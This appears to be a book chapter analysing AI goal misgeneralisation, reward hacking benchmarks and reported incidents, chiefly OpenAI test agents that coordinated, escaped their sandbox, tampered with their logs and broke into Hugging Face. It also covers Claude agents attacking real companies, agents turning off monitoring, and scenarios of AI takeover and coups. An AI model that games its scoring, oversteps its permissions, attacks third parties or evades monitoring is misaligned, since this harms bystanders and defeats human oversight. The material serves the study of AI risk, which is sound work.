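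Networks trained on other games made different mistakes. One earned points for opening chests, each of which needed a key, and was trained where there were many chests and few keys. When the researchers made keys plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Collecting keys had helped it score during training, and it continued to collect them when extra keys no longer helped. Another network learned to find a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. Nothing in its training had indicated whether the colour or the shape mattered.

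Langosco and colleagues describe these networks as pursuing the wrong goal, but only in a limited sense. In a small grid world, they compared how well two explanations fitted a machine's movements, that it was heading for a particular square or that it was following arbitrary instructions. They gave a machine that always went to the goal's old position a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, and one that had memorised a route and got lost from a new starting point a probability of only 0.07. A machine could therefore count as goal-directed just by heading for a particular place from wherever it started. Langosco and colleagues did not claim that their networks were searching through possible plans, and their experiments did not test whether a network would protect itself.

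### Metal and moving

The robot hunter could easily go wrong in the same way. Suppose the firm trains it in a simulated yard where every enemy robot is metal and moves, and nothing else is both. "Attack enemy robots" and "attack anything metal and moving" then earn the same score, and the second may be easier to learn from camera images. A hunter that learned the second rule would catch its first few intruders in the real yard, then attack a bicycle, the neighbour's lawnmower and a man in an electric wheelchair. It would ignore an intruder with a plastic shell, or one that stopped whenever the hunter's camera pointed at it.

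The firm could not have found the fault by checking its scoring rule, because the rule gives no points for wheelchairs. If the CoinRun result carries over, including wheelchairs and plastic robots in a few training sessions would help a great deal. But somebody has to think of including them, and the firm may sell a thousand copies before anyone does.

The attack on the wheelchair passes the orders test because nobody ordered it. This holds even though the hunter only steers towards moving metal and is not the optimal agent assumed in the power-seeking theorem.

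### Reward hacking

A network that misgeneralises its goal scores badly, whereas in reward hacking a machine scores well by doing something its designers did not want. NIST, the US standards agency, describes reward hacking as training that converges on unintended solutions with a high reward. Suppose the hunter's scoring program treats a robot as destroyed once it stops moving. The hunter can then pin a delivery robot against the fence, collect a point, let it go and catch it again.

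Language models do this with office work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives the examples of an assistant that edits the test it is supposed to pass and one that writes the expected answer into its program. The models took such shortcuts even though they understood the task. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic undid part of a model's training after agents learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by writing excessive disclaimers. It also reports that reward gaming contributed to the attack on Hugging Face.

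Some habits that models learn in training are odd and serve no obvious goal. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, describes how OpenAI's models learned in training to mention creatures such as goblins. The company then used some of their output to train newer models, and several of these became fixated on creatures.

Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, published a comparison of current models on 1 December 2026. Its reward-hacking test measures how often an agent gets a good result without doing the task, by exploiting a weakness in its objective or in how its work is checked. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent across 25 scenarios. iAfrica's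 *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives a rate of 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Even the lowest rate matters for an agent that often has the chance to cheat. If an agent had 100 such opportunities in a day and a 0.8 per cent probability of taking each one, it would have about a 55 per cent probability of cheating at least once. This is why Gray Swan wants rates very close to zero.

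The rates also depend heavily on the test. Phan and colleagues, mostly at the Center for AI Safety, gave agents difficult work in ten categories and left a way to cheat in each. In one task, an agent has to work out a photograph's location from visual clues, and the picture's data refer to a file containing the coordinates. Noticing the file is allowed, but trying to read it counts as cheating. The table compares the two sets of results for models that both groups tested.

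| Model | Gray Swan, December 2026 | CheatBench, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Under 10% | 47% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% |

The higher figures are partly due to how Phan and colleagues set the tasks. They usually left the rules implicit, as an interviewer might, and the photograph task told the agent to aim for the highest score it could get. Adding a sentence such as "Don't cheat!" made most agents cheat less, but some still cheated, and one reminder to do its own work raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate. In an earlier test reported by MIRI, such requests did not reduce cheating. The rate was 80 per cent with the original instructions, 80 per cent when the agent was asked not to cheat, and 95 per cent when it was asked to use only methods the designer probably intended.

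AISI found attempts to cheat in every model it checked. In 475 hacking tests per model, for example, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat 14.1 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 9.1 per cent of the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no consistent link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, which suggests that the details of training matter a lot. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

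### Do cheating models want the score?

A high rate of cheating does not show that a model is trying to maximise anything. It may have learned a collection of shortcuts that worked in training, as the CoinRun network learned to run right. Phan and colleagues' results seem to fit this explanation. GPT-6 Astra cheated every time on tedious calculations and never when repairing software or drawing pictures. A model that sought only to maximise its assessment would have cheated wherever it found a way that was likely to work, though in some tasks GPT-6 Astra may not have found one. Agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty cheated as often as the others, whereas a maximiser that expected a penalty would not have cheated.

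Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for a manager who was assessing its abilities, and a checking program rejected its first seven attempts. It then searched for a colleague's designs, found the file, and wrote that it should not look at them because using them would misrepresent what it could do. Its next command opened the file, so something other than the intention it had just written down produced that command.

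Other evidence suggests something more like planning. In one of AISI's tests, a setup error had made the task impossible. The model wrote a program and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alarm. This is hard to describe as a reflex, because the model took several steps that nobody had suggested and that made sense only as a way to get the answer. Phan and colleagues also cite an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers deliberately trained a model on tasks with loopholes. In simulated tests, the resulting agents attacked other people's systems to get a higher reward. Training can therefore produce a machine that seeks reward across different situations, at least when researchers set out to make one.

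### Consistent preferences

A maximiser needs a stable ranking of outcomes, and researchers have looked for one in language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which the model would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, because a model might choose the first option whatever it was.

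They then tried to fit all of a model's choices to a single scale. Each outcome x has an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for wavering, and the chance of preferring x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x is worth 1, y is worth 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. If no such scale fits, the model has no consistent ranking.

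The scale fitted larger models better. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for circular preferences, like those that keep Omohundro's traveller going round Memphis, New York and Chicago for ever. A model choosing at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had them in fewer than 1 per cent. Larger models also tended to value a gamble at close to the average value of its possible results, as an expected-score maximiser would.

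Some of the rankings were alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, although it might deny such views if asked directly. Larger models were also more averse to future changes in their values, much as the hunter has reason to block an update. More reassuringly, they tended to give low rankings to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power.

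These findings concern what models say, which can be a poor guide to what they do. Claude Opus 5's protein task shows how quickly the two can diverge. Mazeika and colleagues tested free-form answers, for example by asking which painting a model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option ranked highest by their own earlier choices only just over 60 per cent of the time. A model also gives up nothing by naming a painting. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show present models actively resisting changes to their values.

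### Scattered errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results scatter around that average. Incoherence here means the share of the model's total error that comes from variance.

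Suppose the hunter should leave the lawnmower alone but attacks it each night with probability p. If an attack counts as 1 and leaving it alone as 0, the average squared error is p. Bias accounts for p² of this and variance for p(1 − p), so the incoherence is 1 − p. A hunter that attacks nine nights out of ten is 10 per cent incoherent, and one that attacks one night in ten is 90 per cent incoherent.

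Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. This held even when they compared long and short attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but seemed to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy.

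Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias shrank faster than variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it consistently. The researchers expect harm from advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

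That forecast goes further than their measurements, for two reasons. First, the variance between attempts is little guide to what happens within a single attempt. A hunter that goes after the lawnmower on one night in a hundred, but spends that whole night carefully getting through the fence, would be 99 per cent incoherent, and the neighbour would be no better off for it. Second, the tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues did not think their scoring was seriously flawed. They say that where people train a model on a badly chosen objective, consistent error could come to dominate as the model improves.

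The newer cheating tests show this kind of consistent error. Grok 4.7 cheated in every episode in six of the ten CheatBench categories, so by the same arithmetic its incoherence in those categories was zero. But averaging several attempts removes scatter, as Hägele and colleagues found when they pooled up to 32 answers from one model. Pooling works for exam answers, but it can't correct an action that an agent has already taken and can't undo, such as deleting files.

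The findings on preferences and on errors can be reconciled. Mazeika and colleagues asked models for single-letter answers and pooled them. Hägele and colleagues compared separate attempts at longer tasks and found that the attempts varied most on the longest ones. A model could have quite steady preferences when answering short questions and still fail to act on them consistently over a hundred steps. However, both groups tested models that are now old. Newer agents can often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day, which they could hardly do if their actions were mostly random.

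### Which harms need a maximiser?

The hunter can do a great deal of damage without comparing any outcomes. The table lists some ways it might go wrong and the minimum each would require.

| What the hunter does | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Attacks a lawnmower or a wheelchair | A category that training left too broad |
| Does this in a thousand yards | The same fault, copied |
| Catches and releases one robot for points | A habit that training rewarded |
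| Finds a new way out after the firm mends the gate | The ability to choose actions by their results, for one night |
| Obeys for months until the guards relax, or protects a robot factory to have more targets | A stable goal and long plans |

Only the last row requires something close to a true maximiser, and there is only weak evidence that any ordinary trained network has such a lasting goal. The first three rows require only what engineers have already seen in simple games. These harms can be as deadly as any others, as the Patriot shootdowns were, but better training or a guard at the switch can usually end them.

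The fourth row matters most for present systems. To work around an obstacle, an agent needs only an aim that lasts as long as its task, and does not have to pursue one score for ever. Operators supply such an aim whenever they tell an agent to finish a job. AISI's model, whose only task was to find a hidden string of letters and numbers, tried to break into its examiners' systems to get it. Researchers have also reported tests in which language models interfered with attempts to switch them off, which could reflect either a learned habit of finishing tasks or a calculation that staying on would help.

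## Have AI agents already attacked others without being told to?

The model that tried to get into AISI's systems was working alone, but in July 2026 about 700 AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI had told each agent to attack a practice program, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

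*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. OpenAI and Hugging Face also published reconstructions.

### Impossible tasks and a message board

The test was called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent receives a program with a particular flaw and is told to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters. ExploitGym's developers estimate that the flaw cannot lead to the string in 30 to 40 per cent of the programs, though they did not intend this.

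OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. Each was supposed to work alone, without internet access. About 95 per cent of those that joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure everything the models could do.

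Agents that were stuck found flaws in a shared service for installing software. The flaws let them leave each other messages and reach the internet, and some agents later tampered with the records of their own actions. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

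The agents had the right answers almost from the start. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had found the answers, so they set out to fool this check. OpenAI's version of the program had no such check. The agents could have submitted their answers on the first night and passed, and the attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

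The agents turned to Hugging Face because they thought it might hold records that would reveal how the scoring worked. On 10 July one agent found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online. Early the next morning the same agent took private data from one of Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others stopped their other work to join in. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board around then took part.

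According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. They went from controlling one server to having administrator access to several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. The damage to customers was small. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with hacking tests, according to Hugging Face's findings, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

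Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. It announced the break-in on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but it still did not know whose agents they were. It had tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack code, so it used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the attack with its own test.

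### What the agents were after

Hugging Face first inferred that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents were more interested in the scoring program. They had an AI model read the reasoning that 100 agents wrote around the time they joined the attack and label the motives it found, allowing several per agent.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
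|---|---|
| Learning about the scoring program | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared equipment or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, so small differences between the rows mean little. Many agents also had no clear idea of how the break-in would help them. One of the main coordinators reasoned only that old records might contain something new and that it had plenty of computing budget left to help others.

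The agents knew they were acting outside their task. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of the test. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one refused to take part because it recognised another agent's activity as malicious. OpenAI quotes others that read the message board and did not join in.

Some agents were inconsistent about what they refused to do. One could have deleted Hugging Face's machines and decided not to, but kept using stolen credentials. Another asked the group for permission to email a researcher with a polite request for access to some data. An agent in the group vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), while the break-in continued.

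No agent told a human what was happening. In their scan, the investigators found three to six agents that had considered doing so. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its job. Others saw no easy way to reach anyone and did not look for one.

### Volunteers and recruiters

Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. The clearest example is learning about the scoring program, because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could never watch its own work being scored. Agents still running could learn from another agent's submission, but only if the submitting agent was willing to risk spoiling its own result.

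Several were, at first mostly agents near the end of their budgets. Later, some agents recruited and pressured others. One with a very large budget left was told to sacrifice itself, and agreed after reasoning that its chances were probably close to zero anyway. In a different experiment, an agent volunteered to try an action that might crash its machine, promised to report back, and sent no further messages. Within ten minutes the others were posting warnings not to repeat it.

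The group was inefficient. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and took their silence as consent. Agents overwrote each other's work and complained about it. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. But at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

These agents rarely tried to let others take the risks and then use what the others learned, as a machine that maximised only its own score would have done. OpenAI believes that they began communicating without permission because it had trained its models to cooperate on shared tasks, and the habit had spread to tasks they were supposed to do alone. If so, much of their apparent altruism may have been habit.

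The cooperation also let a project outlive the agents that began it. The agent that started the message board was running low on budget when a newer agent appeared with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent handed over its notes, and the second went on to direct hundreds of others. Similarly, a robot hunter with a dying battery could leave the next one a map of the hole in the fence, and neither would need a goal that lasted beyond its own night's work.

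### Who set the limits of the investigation

OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions to investigate. The investigation therefore did not cover the training in May, when agents began leaving each other messages, or a later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It also did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had been good enough, which is the main issue in California's lawsuit.

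OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public. The investigators point out some of the cuts, including some details of how the main model was trained, and say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets, so the investigators paraphrased the rest.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 records of agents' runs, many of them millions of words long. They could not question the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, for most of the reading, and could not rule out that it misled them. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more trustworthy than the explanation of motives.

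Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge knowing that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected some of their decisions about wording and cuts, but they stand by their conclusions.

### The attack on the four tests

The attack was not beyond human ability. Willison (2026), a software developer who summarised Hugging Face's findings, reports the company's view that a human attacker could have found and used the same flaws, and that the main difference was speed.

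A column in SC Media, *Why human-speed defense has failed*, argues that no human attacker could have kept up such a volume of work, which is true of one person but not of a team. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) covers about 17,600 actions over roughly four and a half days. At one action a minute, these would take one person 37 eight-hour days, or eight people about four and a half. If each action needed five minutes' thought, finishing in the same time would take about 40 people. Both team sizes are probably underestimates, because Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered. The attack passes the scale test, but by much less than Knight Capital's losses did.

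It also passes the cooperation test. If a company ordered 40 of its engineers to break into another company, some would surely refuse and one might call the police. More than nine in ten of the agents on the message board joined in, and none reported it. OpenAI did not want their help, but an operator who did want to attack somebody would find such agents very useful.

The case is strongest on whether the agents acted without human orders. OpenAI had told them to hack something else, using only the flaw they had been given, and had warned them that other methods would fail. By the end, some agents were following orders from other agents. One objected to running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then dropped its objection when another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline.

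### Incidents at other laboratories

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three more incidents. In each, Anthropic had told a Claude model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the internet connected.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 could not get into its target, a fictional company that shared its name with a real internet address. In four runs it attacked the real company instead, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, including one that belonged to a security company. It then used stolen credentials from that company to get further into the company's systems. KSAT's *Anthropic says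 its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that two of the three victims had not noticed the attacks.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) discloses a fourth case, from January 2026, that the company's first search missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its practice target, which made its task impossible. The model tried to quit eight times but had no way to do so, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. It then attacked a stranger's machine, apparently believing that the machine was part of the exercise. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

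Most of these cases are less worrying than the attack on Hugging Face, because the models had false information about where they were and probably would not repeat the mistake if they knew the target was real. OpenAI's agents knew that Hugging Face was real. Opus 4.7 falls in between. It sometimes continued after working out that the company was probably real, though in two of its four runs it decided that the testers must have included the company on purpose.

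AISI reported another incident on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's tests. This time the testers had deliberately given it internet access, so a faulty connection cannot explain the incident.

### More than halfway to a takeover?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave the most alarming interpretation. In a personal essay published with the report in August, she wrote that the attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover when compared with the reward hacking publicly known six months earlier, in which single agents edited their tests or looked up the answers.

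Many readers took this as a forecast of a takeover within months, and a few days later she explained what she meant. She expects that within about six months, by February 2027, leading agents will be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. That operation could weaken the company's monitoring and draw in newer models. As the company handed more of its work to these models, the operation might gradually gain control of the company, and later of governments that had come to depend on its systems.

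"Halfway" is hard to assess when nobody knows how far away a takeover is. Much of the agents' behaviour also doesn't look like a takeover attempt. They worked hard to fool an automatic scoring program, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people. When Hugging Face cut off their access, one agent assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered. Cotra replies that the agents could easily have been much stealthier if they had tried to fool people, and that the next such group might leave fewer traces.

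Other people think the agents were just trying very hard to finish a task. OpenAI gives a similar explanation, attributing the behaviour to reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a tendency to adopt other agents' goals. Agents with larger budgets were more likely to join the message board, as one would expect if they tried ordinary methods first. OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to break into systems during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it gives customers. A deep-seated desire for power would probably be harder to remove.

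This explanation is persuasive, but it doesn't fully explain why some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help others. It is also not very reassuring. Hugging Face had to rebuild its compromised machines whatever the agents' reasons were, and the explanation gives no reason to expect agents to hold back from attacking a better-defended target if a task leads them there.

### Could OpenAI have seen it coming?

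*The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026), by a security engineer, calls the attack a failure of ordinary security. OpenAI had taken models trained to find software flaws and connected them all to one shared service that could reach the internet. Web browser designers, he points out, have long assumed that attackers will eventually get through any barrier, so they add others behind it.

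Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI also had several warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led staff to agents doing the same during an ExploitGym test, and they decided there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI has since said that it was not running its usual monitoring of agents' reasoning on these tests, and that this monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

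OpenAI had already found its agents outside their limits three times, so it can hardly have been surprised when it happened again. The attack still counts as one the agents made without being told to, because OpenAI did not want it. The agents may only have been trying to finish their task, and OpenAI may still have been careless.

### The lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its safety.

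Besides the Hugging Face hack, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these were the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks. The complaint also cites an October disclosure by OpenAI that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and turn off monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If that is accurate, agents already have one of the abilities that Cotra's route to a takeover requires.

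California wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000, so the other demands matter far more.

OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out, and says it has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked with the attorney general's office. Anthropic's incidents support the objection, but other companies' failures do not show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims. At least eight other states are suing OpenAI, but over harm they say ChatGPT has done to its users.

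OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and said that "no human directed" the agents' actions. California's AB 316 does not allow that lack of human direction as a defence, but it still allows arguments about foreseeability, so the warnings in May and June are very important to the state's case.

Criminal charges would raise a harder question about intent. Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the main US anti-hacking law. He compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that got out of control. A court convicted its author, Robert Morris, although he said he had meant no damage. But Morris deliberately released his program onto other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had been trying to contain its agents.

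## Could AI systems do what no group of people could?

A team of about 40 skilled people could have matched the attack on Hugging Face. No company or government could hire 40 million such people, but some writers expect AI companies to run that many agents one day. Machines no cleverer than people might then overpower humanity. Critics reply that people will have AI to help them too, that planning has limits in an unpredictable world, and that killing eight billion people is harder than people assume.

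### 300 million copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out the argument from numbers in 2022. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he imagined an AI system that can do any job a person could do remotely from a computer, about as well as a skilled person would. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky assumed 10³⁰ calculations for training and 10¹⁴ a second for running one copy, so the computing used for training could run one copy for

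10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. The owner could instead run 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. Copies don't sleep, so they would put in as many hours as more than a billion people with full-time jobs.

Both of Karnofsky's inputs are guesses. With 10²⁸ calculations for training and 10¹⁵ a second for running, the same sum gives only 300,000 copies.

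Current prices also point to a much smaller number. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's Zero Energy network cost about $11 an hour. At that rate, running one agent non-stop costs about $96,000 a year, and a billion dollars pays for roughly 10,000 agents for a year. Running Karnofsky's 300 million would cost $29 trillion a year, about a quarter of the world's annual economic output. That is not affordable yet, even though an AI company pays less than its customers do and prices per task are falling fast.

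Karnofsky asked whether the copies would win a fight against people, leaving aside why they would want one. He expected them to earn money, rent more computers and run more copies. Because people can switch off servers, the copies would need some that nobody would switch off. They might persuade or pay people to rent property for them, or use a company's servers while making them appear to be doing the company's work. He asked readers who doubt that software without bodies could be dangerous to imagine a planet full of skilled, hostile people who could reach Earth only through the internet.

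The weakest step in Karnofsky's argument is his assumption that AI systems around the world would work together, including most of those that people were relying on for help. The attack on Hugging Face gives this some support, but nearly all the agents involved ran on one model, which OpenAI had trained to cooperate. Nobody has shown that models from rival companies would side with one another against people. Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates of computing power Karnofsky used, later investigated the attack and judged it more than halfway to a takeover.

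If each copy is only as able as a person, 300 million copies can do little that 300 million people couldn't. But nobody could persuade 300 million people to overthrow the rest of humanity, so Karnofsky's scenario depends much more on the cooperation test than on the ability test.

### Soldiers who refuse

A person who wants to seize a country needs other people to drive the tanks, guard the television station and arrest the opposition. In August 1991 the Soviet Union's defence minister and the head of the KGB, its security service, joined a coup and sent tanks into Moscow. The KGB's own special forces would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. A plotter can never be sure of getting enough help, though refusal is an unreliable protection, because plenty of soldiers have carried out massacres when told to.

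Suppose each person in a plot has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody in a group of n people does so is

0.99ⁿ,

which is 90 per cent for 10 people, 37 per cent for 100, and about one in 23,000 for 1,000. Large plots are therefore very hard to keep secret.

Copies of one AI model are not independent in this way. If they all respond alike to an order, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the model reports it, the plotter has a 99 per cent chance of not being reported, whether he uses one machine or a thousand. A security firm that wanted to seize the town hall with a thousand robot hunters would need to test only one for obedience. The same similarity can protect the public, because a model that reliably refuses such orders will refuse them in every machine. Real copies are less uniform. At least one agent refused to join the attack on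 Hugging Face, while hundreds took part.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, applied this reasoning to governments and AI companies. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company could secretly train its models to serve him, and an army might then install them without knowing this. A few officials could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan, persuade people and develop weapons. Davidson and colleagues recommend checking models for hidden loyalties, giving several institutions access to the best systems, and buying military AI from more than one supplier, so that a plotter would have to corrupt them all.

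In these scenarios the danger comes from a human operator who controls the machines. The harm fails the orders test because somebody wants the coup, and it doesn't require a maximiser. A perfectly obedient robot would serve the plotter best. But the plotter might not stay in charge. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who seizes power this way has to trust the machines, with few people left to keep them in check, so a disloyal system could easily take power for itself.

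No army can yet operate without people. Ukraine, for example, still needs crews for its interceptors. But a coup needs fewer people than a war, and the plotter has to replace with AI systems only those whose refusal would stop it.

### The chief executive and the doctor

In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman argued that by the time a dangerous AI exists, people will have powerful AI tools of their own. They therefore objected to the common takeover scenario in which advanced AI faces people as they are now. They distinguished short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or winning a chess game, from long-term ones, such as raising a company's value over a decade. The fair comparison, in their view, is between an AI with long-term goals and people helped by AI that has only short-term ones. To illustrate this, they imagined two competing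 firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI.

They argued that loss of control requires two things: that somebody builds a powerful AI with long-term goals, and that in several important fields no other kind of AI can compete with it. They accepted the first for the sake of argument and disputed the second.

Their main reason is that the world is chaotic, so extra intelligence helps less the further ahead one plans. Suppose small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately allows about ten more doublings before the forecast becomes useless, which extends it by only about 20 days. If business and politics behave similarly, a brilliant planner cannot predict much further ahead than an ordinary one.

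Barak and Edelman supported this with data on Swedish men from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues, which used the army's entrance tests. The average man scores about 5, and the standard deviation is two points.

| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
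| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |

Barak and Edelman argued that if fast reasoning were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent on cognitive tests, about three standard deviations above average. The heads of large companies score less than one standard deviation above average, and lower than doctors, who earn a third as much.

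The same figures can also be read as more worrying, because chief executives' average scores rise with company size, from 5.8 to 6.2 to 6.7, as one would expect if intelligence helped. Companies also choose leaders for experience, connections and ambition, so the averages cannot show how much more a cleverer leader would achieve. Nor can data on Swedish men show what happens when intelligence is far outside the human range.

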